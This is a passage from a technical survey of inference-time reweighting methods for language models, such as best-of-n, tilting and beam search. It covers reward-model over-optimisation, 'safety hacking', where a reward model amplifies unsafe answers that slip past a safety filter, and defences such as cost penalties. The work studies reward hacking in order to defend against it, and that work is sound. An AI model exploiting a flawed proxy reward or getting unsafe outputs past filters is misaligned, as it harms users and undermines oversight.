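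Search can also over-optimise a model that reinforcement learning has already adjusted. *From r to Q* (2024) used beam search on a 6-billion-parameter model trained this way to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the summaries higher with two beams than with one. With five or seven beams, the summaries became much longer and GPT-4 rated them worse, even though it tends to favour length.

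Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, measured the true accuracy of beam search with two scorers. One scorer was the model's own likelihood for the text, and the other was a process reward model trained on mathematics. They tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. At width k, beam search generated k² candidates at each step and kept k of them. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

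| Model and scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, likelihood | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, likelihood | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral-7B, likelihood | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, process reward model | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, process reward model | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B, process reward model | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

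Using likelihood did not help any model, and two became less accurate at larger widths. Those declines are uncertain, since the standard errors at width 4 were 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral. With the process reward model, all three models were most accurate at width 4. No larger width was tested, because a single run on one subject took about a week on one graphics card. The experiment therefore does not show whether accuracy starts to fall at some larger width, or at which one.

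Dalal and colleagues explain the results with a formula for the largest useful number of candidates:

n = 1 + exp( Δ² / (2σ²) ),

where Δ is the quality gap between correct and incorrect candidates and σ is the standard deviation of the scorer's noise. The formula comes from comparing Δ with the boost that the highest-scoring wrong candidate gets from lucky noise. But the model behind it assumes exactly one correct candidate, however many candidates there are. Adding candidates then only adds wrong ones, so accuracy has to fall. If the share of correct candidates stayed fixed, noise of this kind would not cause a decline, as the analysis by Yano and colleagues implies.

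The experiment does not test the formula either, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ. They inferred the useful widths from the accuracies in the table. A drop in accuracy below that of width 1 is better evidence that likelihood systematically favours some wrong steps, as it did in the sharpening experiments.

One suggested warning sign is a small gap between the two highest scores at each step, which can be measured without true rewards. In one subject, the gap in likelihood scores was below 0.1 in 44% of selections, so the scorer often barely separated the top two options. This check can reveal when a scorer provides little information, but it would miss a mistake that scores well above the alternatives, such as the hack in the four-answer example.

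They also suggest comparing beam widths 1 and 2 on a small set of questions with known answers. This measures true reward directly, though a gain at width 2 does not rule out a loss at width 10. Calibration also takes more work here than for soft best-of-n. Changing the beam width or token-level β changes the text the model goes on to write, so each setting needs new answers and new judgements of their quality.

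## Is reweighting safe when a safety filter screens the outputs first?

Many systems use one trained model, a safety filter, to reject answers that look harmful, and another, a reward model, to rank the rest. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google chat system built this way. It dropped every candidate reply whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, then returned the remaining reply with the highest predicted quality.

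Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse the best-of-n version:

1. Draw n answers from the base model.
2. Score each answer for safety and drop those below a threshold.
3. Return the remaining answer with the highest proxy reward, or decline to answer if none remains.

Safety hacking occurs when this pipeline returns an answer that passes the filter but is unsafe. Declining to answer doesn't count.

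### Contamination and amplification

Contamination means that the filter accepts some unsafe answers. Amplification happens when the reward model ranks those answers highly, so that they make up a larger share of what users receive than of what the filter accepts.

If the pipeline returns a random accepted answer, increasing the number of draws, n, does not make an unsafe answer more likely on a given prompt. When 2% of accepted answers are unsafe, the returned answer is unsafe 2% of the time for any n. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes the same argument about a model that rewrites programs until they pass a set of tests, where more attempts cannot reduce the share of passing programs that are wrong. Across many problems, the error rate can still rise with more attempts, because harder problems tend to need more attempts and wrong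 programs pass more often on them. With a penalty for wrong programs, the best number of attempts in the paper was often below 10, even when computation was treated as free.

With amplification, the risk can grow with n on a single prompt. Let ε be the probability that one draw is unsafe and passes the filter, and suppose the reward model scores all such answers above every safe one. The pipeline then returns an unsafe answer whenever the sample contains one, which has probability

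1 − (1 − ε)^n.

| ε | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | >99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

The hack D in the four-answer example follows the first row. A filter ten times better allows only ten times as many draws at the same risk. The usual measures of accuracy don't reveal this risk. In the case that Wachi and colleagues construct, the filter's root-mean-square error is its threshold times √ε. With a threshold of 0.95 and ε at 0.01%, the error is less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

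Unsafe answers do not have to outscore every safe one for this to happen. Let S(t) be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let U(t) be the same probability for unsafe answers. Wachi and colleagues prove that safety hacking becomes certain as n grows if there is a score t_n for each n such that

n S(t_n) → 0 and n U(t_n) → ∞.

In words, there is a score so high that the sample almost never contains a safe answer above it, but contains more and more unsafe ones. Yano and colleagues analysed the same problem for correct and incorrect answers, but here only answers that pass the filter are included. As in their analysis, if true rewards are bounded and errors are normally distributed, it is enough for the errors to have a larger spread on unsafe answers than on safe ones.

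Making the filter stricter reduces ε but also causes more wrongful rejections. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports that stricter thresholds let through fewer harmful requests but refused more legitimate ones. Wrongful rejections matter less when the pipeline can draw again. According to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), when the scorer gives a yes or no, wrongly rejected answers only slow best-of-n down, while wrongly accepted ones permanently cap its accuracy. A strict filter therefore suits a large n, although it will still leave some legitimate requests with no accepted answer.

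### A simulation

Wachi and colleagues first tested the theory on three invented classes of answer.

| Class | Share of draws | Passes filter | True reward | Standard deviation of proxy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 39% | Yes | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe, missed by filter | 1% | Yes | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Rejected | 60% | No | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The reward model's scores are right on average for every class, but their errors are five times as large on the unsafe answers that the filter misses. Of the answers the pipeline returned, 2.3% were unsafe at n = 1 and 99.96% at n = 8,192. The average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. Choosing at random among the accepted answers kept the unsafe share near its starting level.

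Most operators draw far fewer than 8,192 answers. The unsafe share, calculated from the table, is about 14% for n = 100 and 69% for n = 1,000, so the danger is already substantial at n = 100.

The result depends heavily on the size of the reward model's errors. When the errors on unsafe answers that the filter missed had a standard deviation of 0.6, the unsafe share at n = 8,192 was 70%. When the standard deviation was 0.2, the same as for safe answers, drawing more answers made the pipeline safer. The unsafe share fell to zero by n = 32 because the reward model reliably scored the unsafe answers lower.

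### The language-model experiment

For a more realistic test, Wachi and colleagues took harmful requests from three public safety benchmarks, using 714 for testing and 179 for calibration. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, generated 256 answers to each request. Llama Guard 3, an open safety model with 8 billion parameters, filtered the answers. The reward model was either Beaver (7 billion parameters) or Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion).

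The table gives the percentage of returned answers that were unsafe. The last two columns split the best-of-256 figure into cases where every accepted answer was unsafe and cases where an unsafe answer outscored all the safe ones. Because of rounding, these two columns may not add up exactly to the best-of-256 figure. In the last row, ShieldGemma, a 2-billion-parameter model, replaces Llama Guard as the filter.

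| Filter and reward model | One draw | Best-of-256 | No safe answer to choose | Unsafe answer outscored safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1 | 13.4 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1 | 14.8 | 1.0 | 13.8 |

Drawing more answers made the output less safe when Beaver ranked them and safer when Skywork did. The candidates, the filter's decisions and the safety labels were identical in the first two rows, so only the reward model's ranking can explain the difference. As n grew, Beaver's own scores rose, while scores from a language model judging both safety and usefulness fell.

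This swap is stronger evidence of amplification than the split in the last two columns. At n = 1, an unsafe answer has no safe answer to outscore, so the last column starts at zero. It would rise with n even if the pipeline picked accepted answers at random, and it also rises with Skywork, even though the total falls. Random choice among the accepted answers is a fairer baseline, and best-of-n with Beaver moved further above it as n increased.

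Beaver's training probably explains part of its behaviour. Beaver is the helpfulness model from Safe RLHF, a project that trained separate models on judgements of helpfulness and judgements of harm. On a harmful request, an answer that complies may well look more helpful than a refusal, so ranking by helpfulness alone leaves the filter as the only safeguard. Wachi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

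The effect is much smaller than in the simulation. An increase from 9.1% to 13.4% matters to an operator, but 13.4% is far below the near-certainty that the theorem describes, and the experiment did not test more than 256 draws. The increase with ShieldGemma is less certain, since the standard errors were 1.0 points at n = 1 and 1.3 at n = 256. All of these rates were measured on harmful requests, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use.

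The percentages understate the change because they leave out requests that the pipeline declined to answer. With ShieldGemma, the pipeline declined 14.2% of requests at n = 1 but 1.3% at n = 256, because a larger sample almost always contains an output that the filter accepts. Across all requests, the share that received an unsafe output rose from roughly 10% to 15%.

### Who decides what is unsafe?

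In this experiment, a classifier from HarmBench, one of the three benchmarks, labeled answers as safe or unsafe, without human labelers. "Safety hacking" here means that Llama Guard accepted an answer that the HarmBench classifier rejected. Some of these cases will be mistakes by the HarmBench classifier, and Wachi and colleagues say that they do not treat its labels as the truth.

Other work suggests caution about such labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated safety judges with human ratings of models' responses to adversarial attacks and found that single judges were noisy. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges recognised explicit harms such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

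Random labelling errors would mostly make the comparison between Beaver and Skywork less clear, but a systematic error could bias it. If the classifier tends to flag long, detailed answers and Beaver tends to prefer them, some of the increase in flagged answers would reflect a shift in style. Human ratings of a few hundred selected answers from each reward model would show how much of the difference is real.

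### Limiting concentration

One defence is to apply the chi-squared rule to the accepted answers only. Wachi and colleagues do this after capping the proxy rewards at both ends, so that no single score can dominate. They also prove a bound for any method that chooses among accepted answers. Let s be the share of accepted answers that are unsafe, and let κ be the method's coverage coefficient, measured against the base model's accepted answers instead of all its answers. Then

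probability of an unsafe answer ≤ s + √((κ − 1) s (1 − s)).

If κ is 1, the method chooses at random and the probability is s. For the chi-squared rule, κ is at most 1 plus the range of the capped rewards divided by γ. This bound does not depend on n, so the risk stays below a fixed limit however many draws are made.

The ceiling on the unsafe share can be high. It is 34% in the simulation, where s is 2.5%, the capped rewards range from 0 to 4, and γ is 1. The rule's actual unsafe share was much lower, between 1.5% and 2.4% at every n. At n = 8,192, weakening the limit by lowering γ to 0.1 raised the share to 4.2%, and lowering γ to 0.02 raised it to 15.2%.

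In the language-model experiment, the rule stayed closer to random choice than best-of-n did when Beaver ranked the answers. But with Skywork at n = 256, the rule returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain best-of-n. The rule keeps its output close to the accepted answers, 9.1% of which were unsafe, so it also keeps the rate of unsafe answers close to 9.1%. Without that constraint, a reward model that ranks safe answers higher can lower the rate further. The rule had the same weakness on mathematics questions.

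An operator who knows nothing about the reward model's ranking may reasonably accept this drawback to cap the risk. But the operator can check the ranking. For any score *t*, if the expected number of accepted answers above *t* in the sample is at most *a* for safe answers and at least *b* for unsafe ones, with *a* below 1, the chance of safety hacking is at least (1 − *a*)(1 − e^(−*b*)). With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 3, it is at least 85%. Estimating *a* and *b* requires safety labels for high-scoring accepted answers, which the operator could also use to check whether another reward model ranks the same answers more safely, as Skywork did.

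A simpler option is to select from fewer answers at a time. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) found that standard best-of-n wrongly accepted more unacceptable answers as n rose, even as average reward improved. Splitting a budget of 32 draws into two rounds of 16 cut these errors from 210 to 63, while average true reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. The experiment concerned acceptable quality in general, so it does not show that smaller rounds would reduce safety errors as much for as little loss of reward.

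### Putting a price on harm

A pass-or-fail filter discards information. An answer that barely passes competes on equal terms with one that is clearly harmless. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use a cost model instead, which gives each answer a harm score c(x,y), and rank answers by

r(x,y) − λ c(x,y).

Here λ is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of harm, c. To set it, they add a condition to the tilting objective that the average harm must not exceed a limit τ. For a given λ, the best distribution is the ordinary tilt with r − λc in place of r. Raising λ never increases this distribution's average harm, so a binary search can find the smallest λ that meets the limit. If the tilt already meets the limit without a penalty, λ is zero.

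The calibration used 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. To guard against a difference between these prompts and later ones, Chittepu and colleagues recalculated λ on 10,000 random resamples of the data and chose a value near the top of the resulting range. This took about two minutes. The search relies on the cost model's scores, so no one had to supply true safety labels.

The table shows what happened with best-of-20 and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the budget became stricter.

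| Budget τ | Price λ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | Not achievable | |

The method met every achievable budget. The tradeoff with reward steepens sharply near −4.5 because the sampled answers offer few further reductions in cost, and obtaining them requires a λ large enough for cost to outweigh reward.

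The budgets are hard to interpret because a cost model's scores, like a reward model's, have no absolute scale. The same score can indicate different amounts of harm on different prompts. Chittepu and colleagues chose a budget of −4 for Llama and 0.8 for a Qwen model of similar size, based on each model's initial average cost. A budget therefore limits harm only relative to the starting model.

The formal guarantee is that, with enough calibration prompts and enough answers to each, the estimate of λ is close to the ideal value with high probability. But the error it allows grows exponentially with the size of the scores. With 20 answers per prompt, the allowed error would be almost four times the largest error possible, even if reward and penalty together never exceeded 1 in size and the KL penalty had a weight of 1. The results in the table are better evidence that the calibration works.

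A limit on average cost also permits rare, serious harm. If 95% of answers have a cost of −5 and 5% have a cost of 15, the average is −4, which meets the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty that is more conservative than a penalty on the average, but notes that drawing more answers leads to the best one only if the reward and cost models are accurate. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) tracks a safety state during generation and aims for the stronger guarantee that answers will be safe with probability 1.

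Chittepu and colleagues compared methods on 1,024 test prompts, using separate reward and cost models to judge the answers. For Llama, best-of-20 with the calibrated penalty weight of 0.6 gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the inference-time methods. Without a penalty, its answers were highly harmful. With a weight of 2.0, they were less helpful and only a little safer. Safe RLHF, which trains the model under the same kind of cost limit, did better than any of the inference-time methods. The token-by-token methods produced less helpful answers than the starting model.

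When GPT-4o-mini judged the same answers, changing λ had almost no effect on either score. Chittepu and colleagues argue that this judge fails to separate the two qualities, because its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the other evaluators. That is plausible, but the improvement in safety still lacks independent support. The evaluators that did detect it came from the Safe RLHF project. Some of that project's researchers also helped build the dataset used to train the reward and cost models, so the evaluators and those models may miss the same problems.

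Penalising harm does not remove the risk of safety hacking, because the cost model can also be wrong. An unsafe answer would still be selected if the cost model underestimated its harm and the reward model overrated it, and a larger sample is more likely to contain such an answer. An operator could filter first and then rank the accepted answers by r − λc, which would penalise those that barely passed, but neither paper tested this combination.

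## What do the gains cost in output quality, variety and computation?

Reweighting is meant to improve output quality, but it may also make answers longer or more alike, and it takes more computation per request. Researchers usually summarise the change in outputs with one number, the KL divergence from the base model, and compare methods by plotting expected reward against it.

### Reward against distance from the base model

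Tilting gives the highest possible curve on such a plot. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove that any method close to this curve must have an output distribution similar to the tilt's. If another method has no more KL divergence than the tilt and an expected reward lower by ε, its output distribution is at most βε nats from the tilt's.

This plot shows the reward used for selection, which is normally the proxy. In the four-answer example, best-of-10 has a KL divergence of 1.24 nats and an expected proxy reward of 2.08. A tilt with the same divergence (β = 1.34) has an expected proxy reward of 2.33, so it looks better on the plot. But its expected true reward is 0.51, compared with 0.78 for best-of-10.

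Mroueh proves that if the base model's scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no method can raise the expected reward by more than σ√(2 KL), where KL is the KL divergence from the base model. For a given KL, this limit depends only on the scores of the base model's own answers. Tilting reaches the limit exactly when those scores are normally distributed.

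Many papers replace expected reward with the win rate, the chance that a method's answer beats a single draw from the base model. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) prefer this measure in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* because preference data shows which answer is better but not by how much. An answer's chance of outscoring a single draw is its reward quantile under the base model, so tilting by quantiles instead of raw scores gives the highest win rate at a given KL divergence. Best-of-n, whose win rate is n/(n + 1), comes very close to this optimum.

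The table shows both measures, assuming normally distributed proxy scores without ties. Gains are in standard deviations of the score.

| n | KL, nats | Best-of-n gain | Highest possible gain | Best-of-n win rate | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.42 | 1.55 | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 98.5% | 98.5% |

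A win rate measured with the proxy can be as misleading as a proxy reward. In the four-answer example, with ties counted as half a win, best-of-100 beats a single draw 96% of the time under the proxy but 33% under the true reward. Sriraman and Block analyse reward hacking in terms of win rate and find that best-of-n is still vulnerable. They propose a variant that provably removes reward hacking while keeping the best achievable statistical performance, and prove that earlier approaches don't reach it.

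Best-of-n can also approach the ordinary tilt under strong assumptions. Yang and colleagues prove this for long texts in which every token is independent and the reward is a sum over tokens. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to models whose next token depends on a fixed number of previous tokens, with a reward that sums local scores. In both proofs, n grows exponentially with length. A 500-token answer needs e^5, or about 150, draws at 0.01 nats per token, but about 5 × 10^21 at 0.1. The newer proof also concerns the gap per token, which can shrink to zero even if the gap for the whole answer does not.

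For a single output with continuous scores, Balasundaram and Rameshwar find exactly when the two methods coincide. The scores must have a maximum, and the gap between that maximum and a random answer's score must follow an exponential distribution. Most answers then score close to the maximum, and no hack can score far above the good answers the way D does.

### What KL divergence misses

Reweighting can cause a serious problem even when the KL divergence is small. Suppose the base model gives a disastrous answer once in a million requests, and reweighting raises that to once in a hundred. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, less than half that of best-of-2.

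A harmless change can also produce a large divergence from the base model. If the base model begins one answer in a thousand with "Certainly", making every answer begin that way produces a divergence of 6.9 nats. By the usual formula, best-of-n would need about 2,700 draws to reach that divergence.

KL divergence is also hard to measure. Gui and colleagues found that trained models differed greatly in answer length, but the estimated KL divergence did not reflect this. They point out that a training method that penalises estimated KL divergence can exploit errors in the estimate, much as it can exploit errors in a reward model. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it never uses such an estimate.

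Total variation distance is easier to interpret because it is the share of probability that has moved from some answers to others. For best-of-n, Mroueh's upper bound on this distance is 25% at n = 2, 70% at n = 10 and 92% at n = 64. With 64 draws, reweighting can therefore replace most of the answers users would have seen, though the base model still writes every answer.

### Length

Best-of-n selects answers by score alone, so it makes them longer only to the extent that longer answers score higher. Gui and colleagues observed little change in length with best-of-8 on a dialogue task, using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. DPO and IPO, two methods that train directly on preference pairs, nearly doubled the average length at similar win rates. However, the researchers had restricted the dialogue data to responses under 500 characters, and they used the same reward model to select answers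 and to determine wins.

In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured length and quality separately. Two small models answered prompts from Arena, a collection of human preference data, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 16, 64 or 256 answers. A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 5, then rated quality from 1 to 10, with instructions to ignore length and style. It also marked unnecessarily verbose answers.

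They repeated the selection with a reward model edited by BiasReducer. This method finds directions in the model's internal features that vary with length, confidence and similar traits, then changes only the final layer to reduce the influence of up to four of these traits on the score.

| Base model and reward model | Quality, n = 16 | Quality, n = 256 | Words, n = 16 | Words, n = 256 | Verbose, n = 16 | Verbose, n = 256 |
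|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 4.84 | 4.96 | 246 | 265 | 65% | 65% |
| Qwen3-4B, edited | 4.97 | 4.97 | 221 | 228 | 55% | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 4.16 | 4.43 | 263 | 267 | 70% | 74% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited | 4.39 | 4.49 | 225 | 225 | 57% | 62% |

Using sixteen times as many draws made the answers slightly longer and hardly improved them. Editing the reward model shortened them by 10% to 17% with the same number of draws, without lowering their quality. In this test, the choice of reward model affected length more than the strength of selection did.

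The comparison starts at n = 16, by which point much of the effect on length may already have occurred. With normally distributed scores, going from 1 draw to 16 raises the expected top score by 1.77 standard deviations, while going from 16 to 256 adds 1.06. If length rises in proportion to score, more than half of the increase between n = 1 and n = 256 comes before n = 16.

An operator can check for this bias without testing many values of n. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) ranks 50 answers to each prompt by reward and calculates the average length at each rank. If the average rises towards the top rank, stronger selection will lengthen the answers.

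The selection rule may also be able to correct for length. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) compared several regularised versions of best-of-n on AlpacaFarm and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A version that regularises by length performed as well as or better than versions based on KL divergence or the Wasserstein distance. The length-based version needs neither token probabilities nor comparisons between answers.

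They also give a reason why penalties of this kind can help. Maximising expected reward minus (1/β) KL is the same as maximising the worst-case reward when an adversary may lower each answer's score by any amounts Δ(y) that satisfy

Σ p(y|x) exp(β Δ(y)) ≤ 1.

A smaller β lets the adversary subtract more, so the method guards against larger errors. The guarantee covers randomised selection but does not directly apply to versions that always return the top answer.

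### Variety, fluency and other tasks

Reweighting can make answers more or less alike, depending on the method. In the four-answer example, two users who ask the same question get the same answer 38% of the time from the base model and 66% of the time from best-of-10. Tilting at β = 1 lowers the base model's 38% to 30%, because it spreads probability more evenly over the four answers.

Best-of-n rarely produces identical texts, because real answers are long. It multiplies the probability of any text by at most n, so if no text has a probability above one in a million, two best-of-64 answers match word for word at most 64 times in a million. Best-of-n is more likely to reduce variety in the kinds of answer that users see. Suppose half of a model's stories are serious and half are playful, and the playful ones score half a standard deviation lower on average. Best-of-64 then returns a playful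 story 23% of the time. Measuring length or estimated KL divergence, as Gui and colleagues did, would not reveal this shift.

Selecting among complete answers should do little harm to fluency, since the base model wrote each answer without interference. Token-by-token steering can harm fluency more. For example, perplexity rose in Deng and Raffel's detoxification test.

Beirami and colleagues describe limits on KL divergence as a way to preserve a model's core capabilities. An operator can also preserve them by turning reweighting off for tasks that the reward model does not cover. Leaving it on can hurt performance. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, selection with the OASST reward model did badly on reasoning tasks outside mathematics, although formatting errors may explain much of the drop.

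### Sixty-four answers of 500 tokens

A system that draws 64 answers of 500 tokens each generates 32,000 tokens to deliver 500, and the reward model must read all 32,000. Processing a token takes roughly the same arithmetic per parameter in either model, so if the two are the same size, the request takes about 128 times the arithmetic of a single unscored answer. With a reward model one-eighth the size, it takes about 72 times as much. These figures leave out the prompt, which the system can process once and reuse.

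Generating answers in parallel can make the delay grow much less than the computation. At 50 tokens per second, an average answer of 500 tokens takes 10 seconds, and 64 such answers take almost 11 minutes in sequence. With enough hardware to generate all 64 at once, the system waits only for the longest. If lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 150 tokens, the longest averages about 850 tokens, or 17 seconds. Scoring adds less time than generation because the reward model can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. But the user cannot start reading until selection is finished, whereas an ordinary chat system shows each word as the model writes it.

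With best-of-Poisson at an average of 64 draws, about one request in a hundred needs 83 or more.

Later draws also add less than earlier ones. Going from 8 draws to 64 multiplies the computation by eight but adds only 0.92 standard deviations of proxy reward, compared with 1.42 for the first eight. Extra draws may even make the answers worse. Ichihara and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which best-of-n got worse beyond 16 draws when 25% of the reward model's training labels were wrong.

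### Ways to cut the cost

A system can save computation by scoring unfinished answers and abandoning the weak ones. Aminian and colleagues mention one such method, speculative rejection sampling (2024), as a way to speed up best-of-n. Suppose a system starts 64 answers that would each run to 500 tokens. If it drops half of them at 100 tokens, drops half of the rest at 200, and finishes the last 16, it generates 14,400 tokens instead of 32,000, a saving of 55%.

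The saving depends on how well early scores predict final ones. If they predict nothing, the result is no better than best-of-16, which needs only 8,000 tokens. An ordinary reward model may well score unfinished text inaccurately, as Rashid and colleagues showed.

Another approach is to vary n by prompt. *AdaBoN* (2025) divides a fixed budget among prompts without extra training, and was tested on 12 pairs of language and reward models. Suppose the proxy scores have a standard deviation of 1 for one prompt and 0.2 for another. Giving the first prompt 86 draws and the second 17 yields about the same total proxy reward as giving each 64, with a fifth fewer draws.

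Allocating draws this way can make reward hacking worse, because a hack with a very high score widens the spread of scores. In the earlier example with two groups of prompts, the standard deviation of the scores is 1.22 in the group where the hack is common and 0.78 in the group where it never occurs. A rule based on spread would give more draws to the first group, even though that group's true reward peaks at n = 3.

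A smaller model could also draft the answers. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (2025) looks for a way to approximate the tilted distribution that soft best-of-n targets with less computation. In principle, answers drawn from a small model with probabilities s(y|x) can replace the base model's own if each is weighted by exp(βr) × p(y|x)/s(y|x). The base model then only has to compute p(y|x) for each draft, which is faster than generating the answer itself.

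This correction becomes unreliable for long answers. If the log of p/s varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1, its sum over 500 tokens has a standard deviation of 2.2. The weights are then so uneven that a single draft can dominate a pool of 64. Correcting after every short step would keep the weights more even.

For a system with many users, training a model to imitate best-of-n may take less computation than running best-of-n for every request. Gui and colleagues trained a model this way, using the best and worst of eight answers to each prompt. Training only on the best answers brought little improvement, and training only on the contrast between the best and worst tended to make very long answers more likely. They therefore combined the two objectives, which brought the model closer to the behaviour of best-of-n than either objective alone.

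Producing eight answers to each of the 106,754 dialogue prompts takes about 854,000 generations. The trained model needs seven fewer generations per request than best-of-8, so it saves that many after about 122,000 requests, not counting the computation used for training. But its selection strength is fixed, so if best-of-8 turns out to be too strong for the reward model, the operator has to train again instead of lowering n.

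### The price of restraint

Protection against a faulty proxy can lower quality when the proxy is accurate. Suppose an operator tunes three methods on the four-answer prompt and the hack then disappears, so the base model produces C 20% of the time and never produces D. The highest possible true reward is 0.90. Best-of-10 reaches 0.87, the chi-squared rule at γ = 0.22 reaches 0.88, and tilting at β = 0.8 reaches 0.67.

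The table compares the main methods. "Labels" are true rewards for a calibration set, and an operator needs them to choose a method's settings well.

| Method | What it must be given | Cost per request | What it loses if the proxy is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Reward model; labels to choose n | n generations and n scorings | Only what a larger n would have found |
| Soft best-of-n | Reward model; labels to choose β | n generations and n scorings | Sometimes returns a lower-scoring answer |
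| Best-of-Poisson | Reward model; labels to choose μ | μ + 1 generations and scorings on average | About the same as best-of-n |
| Sharpened pool | Token probabilities or rewards from each model; labels to fit the weights | n generations, and n scorings by each model | Little, if the weights are fitted again |
| Chi-squared rule | Reward model with a known maximum; labels to choose γ | n generations and n scorings | Part of the gain from the best answers |
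| MBR-BoN | Reward model and similarity model; labels to choose w | n generations and n scorings; comparisons grow with n or n² | Good answers that differ from the rest |
| Caution | Reward model's internal features and a trained predictor; labels to choose the penalty | n generations and about twice the scoring | Good answers that look unfamiliar |
| Token-by-token reweighting | Next-token probabilities and a scorer for unfinished text; labels to choose β | One generation, with k candidates scored at each token | Accuracy, because unfinished text is harder to score |
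| Power sampling | Token probabilities | About 9 times ordinary sampling in Karan and Du's test | All the information in the reward |

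## How does reweighting compare with defences applied during training?

Tilting and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximise the same objective, so the tilted distribution π_β is the optimum for both. If training reached that optimum, the trained model would exploit a faulty proxy exactly as much as an exact tilt of the same strength. In practice neither method reaches it. Best-of-n searches a small pool of answers from a fixed model, while training repeatedly makes a small change to the model and samples from the new version. Experiments are needed to determine how much this difference affects reward hacking.

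### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n with the same proxies

Besides their best-of-n runs, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model against the same proxies in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes small parameter changes to favour answers that score better than expected. Most of these runs had no KL penalty. The gold reward again rose and fell, but along a different curve:

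gold reward = d (a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, as before. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(a/b). The KL divergence at which all the gains are gone is therefore e², or 7.4, times the divergence at the peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-n. The formula can't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods. At any given KL divergence, reinforcement learning gained less and over-optimised less than best-of-n, but this does not show that it is safer. Best-of-n stays close to the base model, and its divergence grows only with log n. Without a KL penalty, the divergence under PPO grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, and some of that movement was unrelated to the reward.

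At equal proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike. In this experiment, best-of-n was better for light optimisation, because reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward and so needed more proxy reward to reach the same gold reward. With further optimisation, reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold reward. The PPO settings were mostly defaults, and the paper warns that others might give different trends. WebGPT gave the opposite ranking, with people preferring its best-of-64 answers more often than those of the model trained with reinforcement learning.

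Newer comparisons are less direct than the 2022 experiment, and none follows both training and reweighting past the peak with a shared proxy. Training beat the inference-time methods in tests by Chittepu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, although the power sampling that Zhang and colleagues tested does not use a reward. *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model revise its answers in response to written feedback based on a reward model. After two rounds, its scores matched or exceeded those of versions trained on preferences. That method rewrites answers instead of reweighting them, and the scores are proxy rewards, so the answers may not be equally good.

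### Ensembles of reward models

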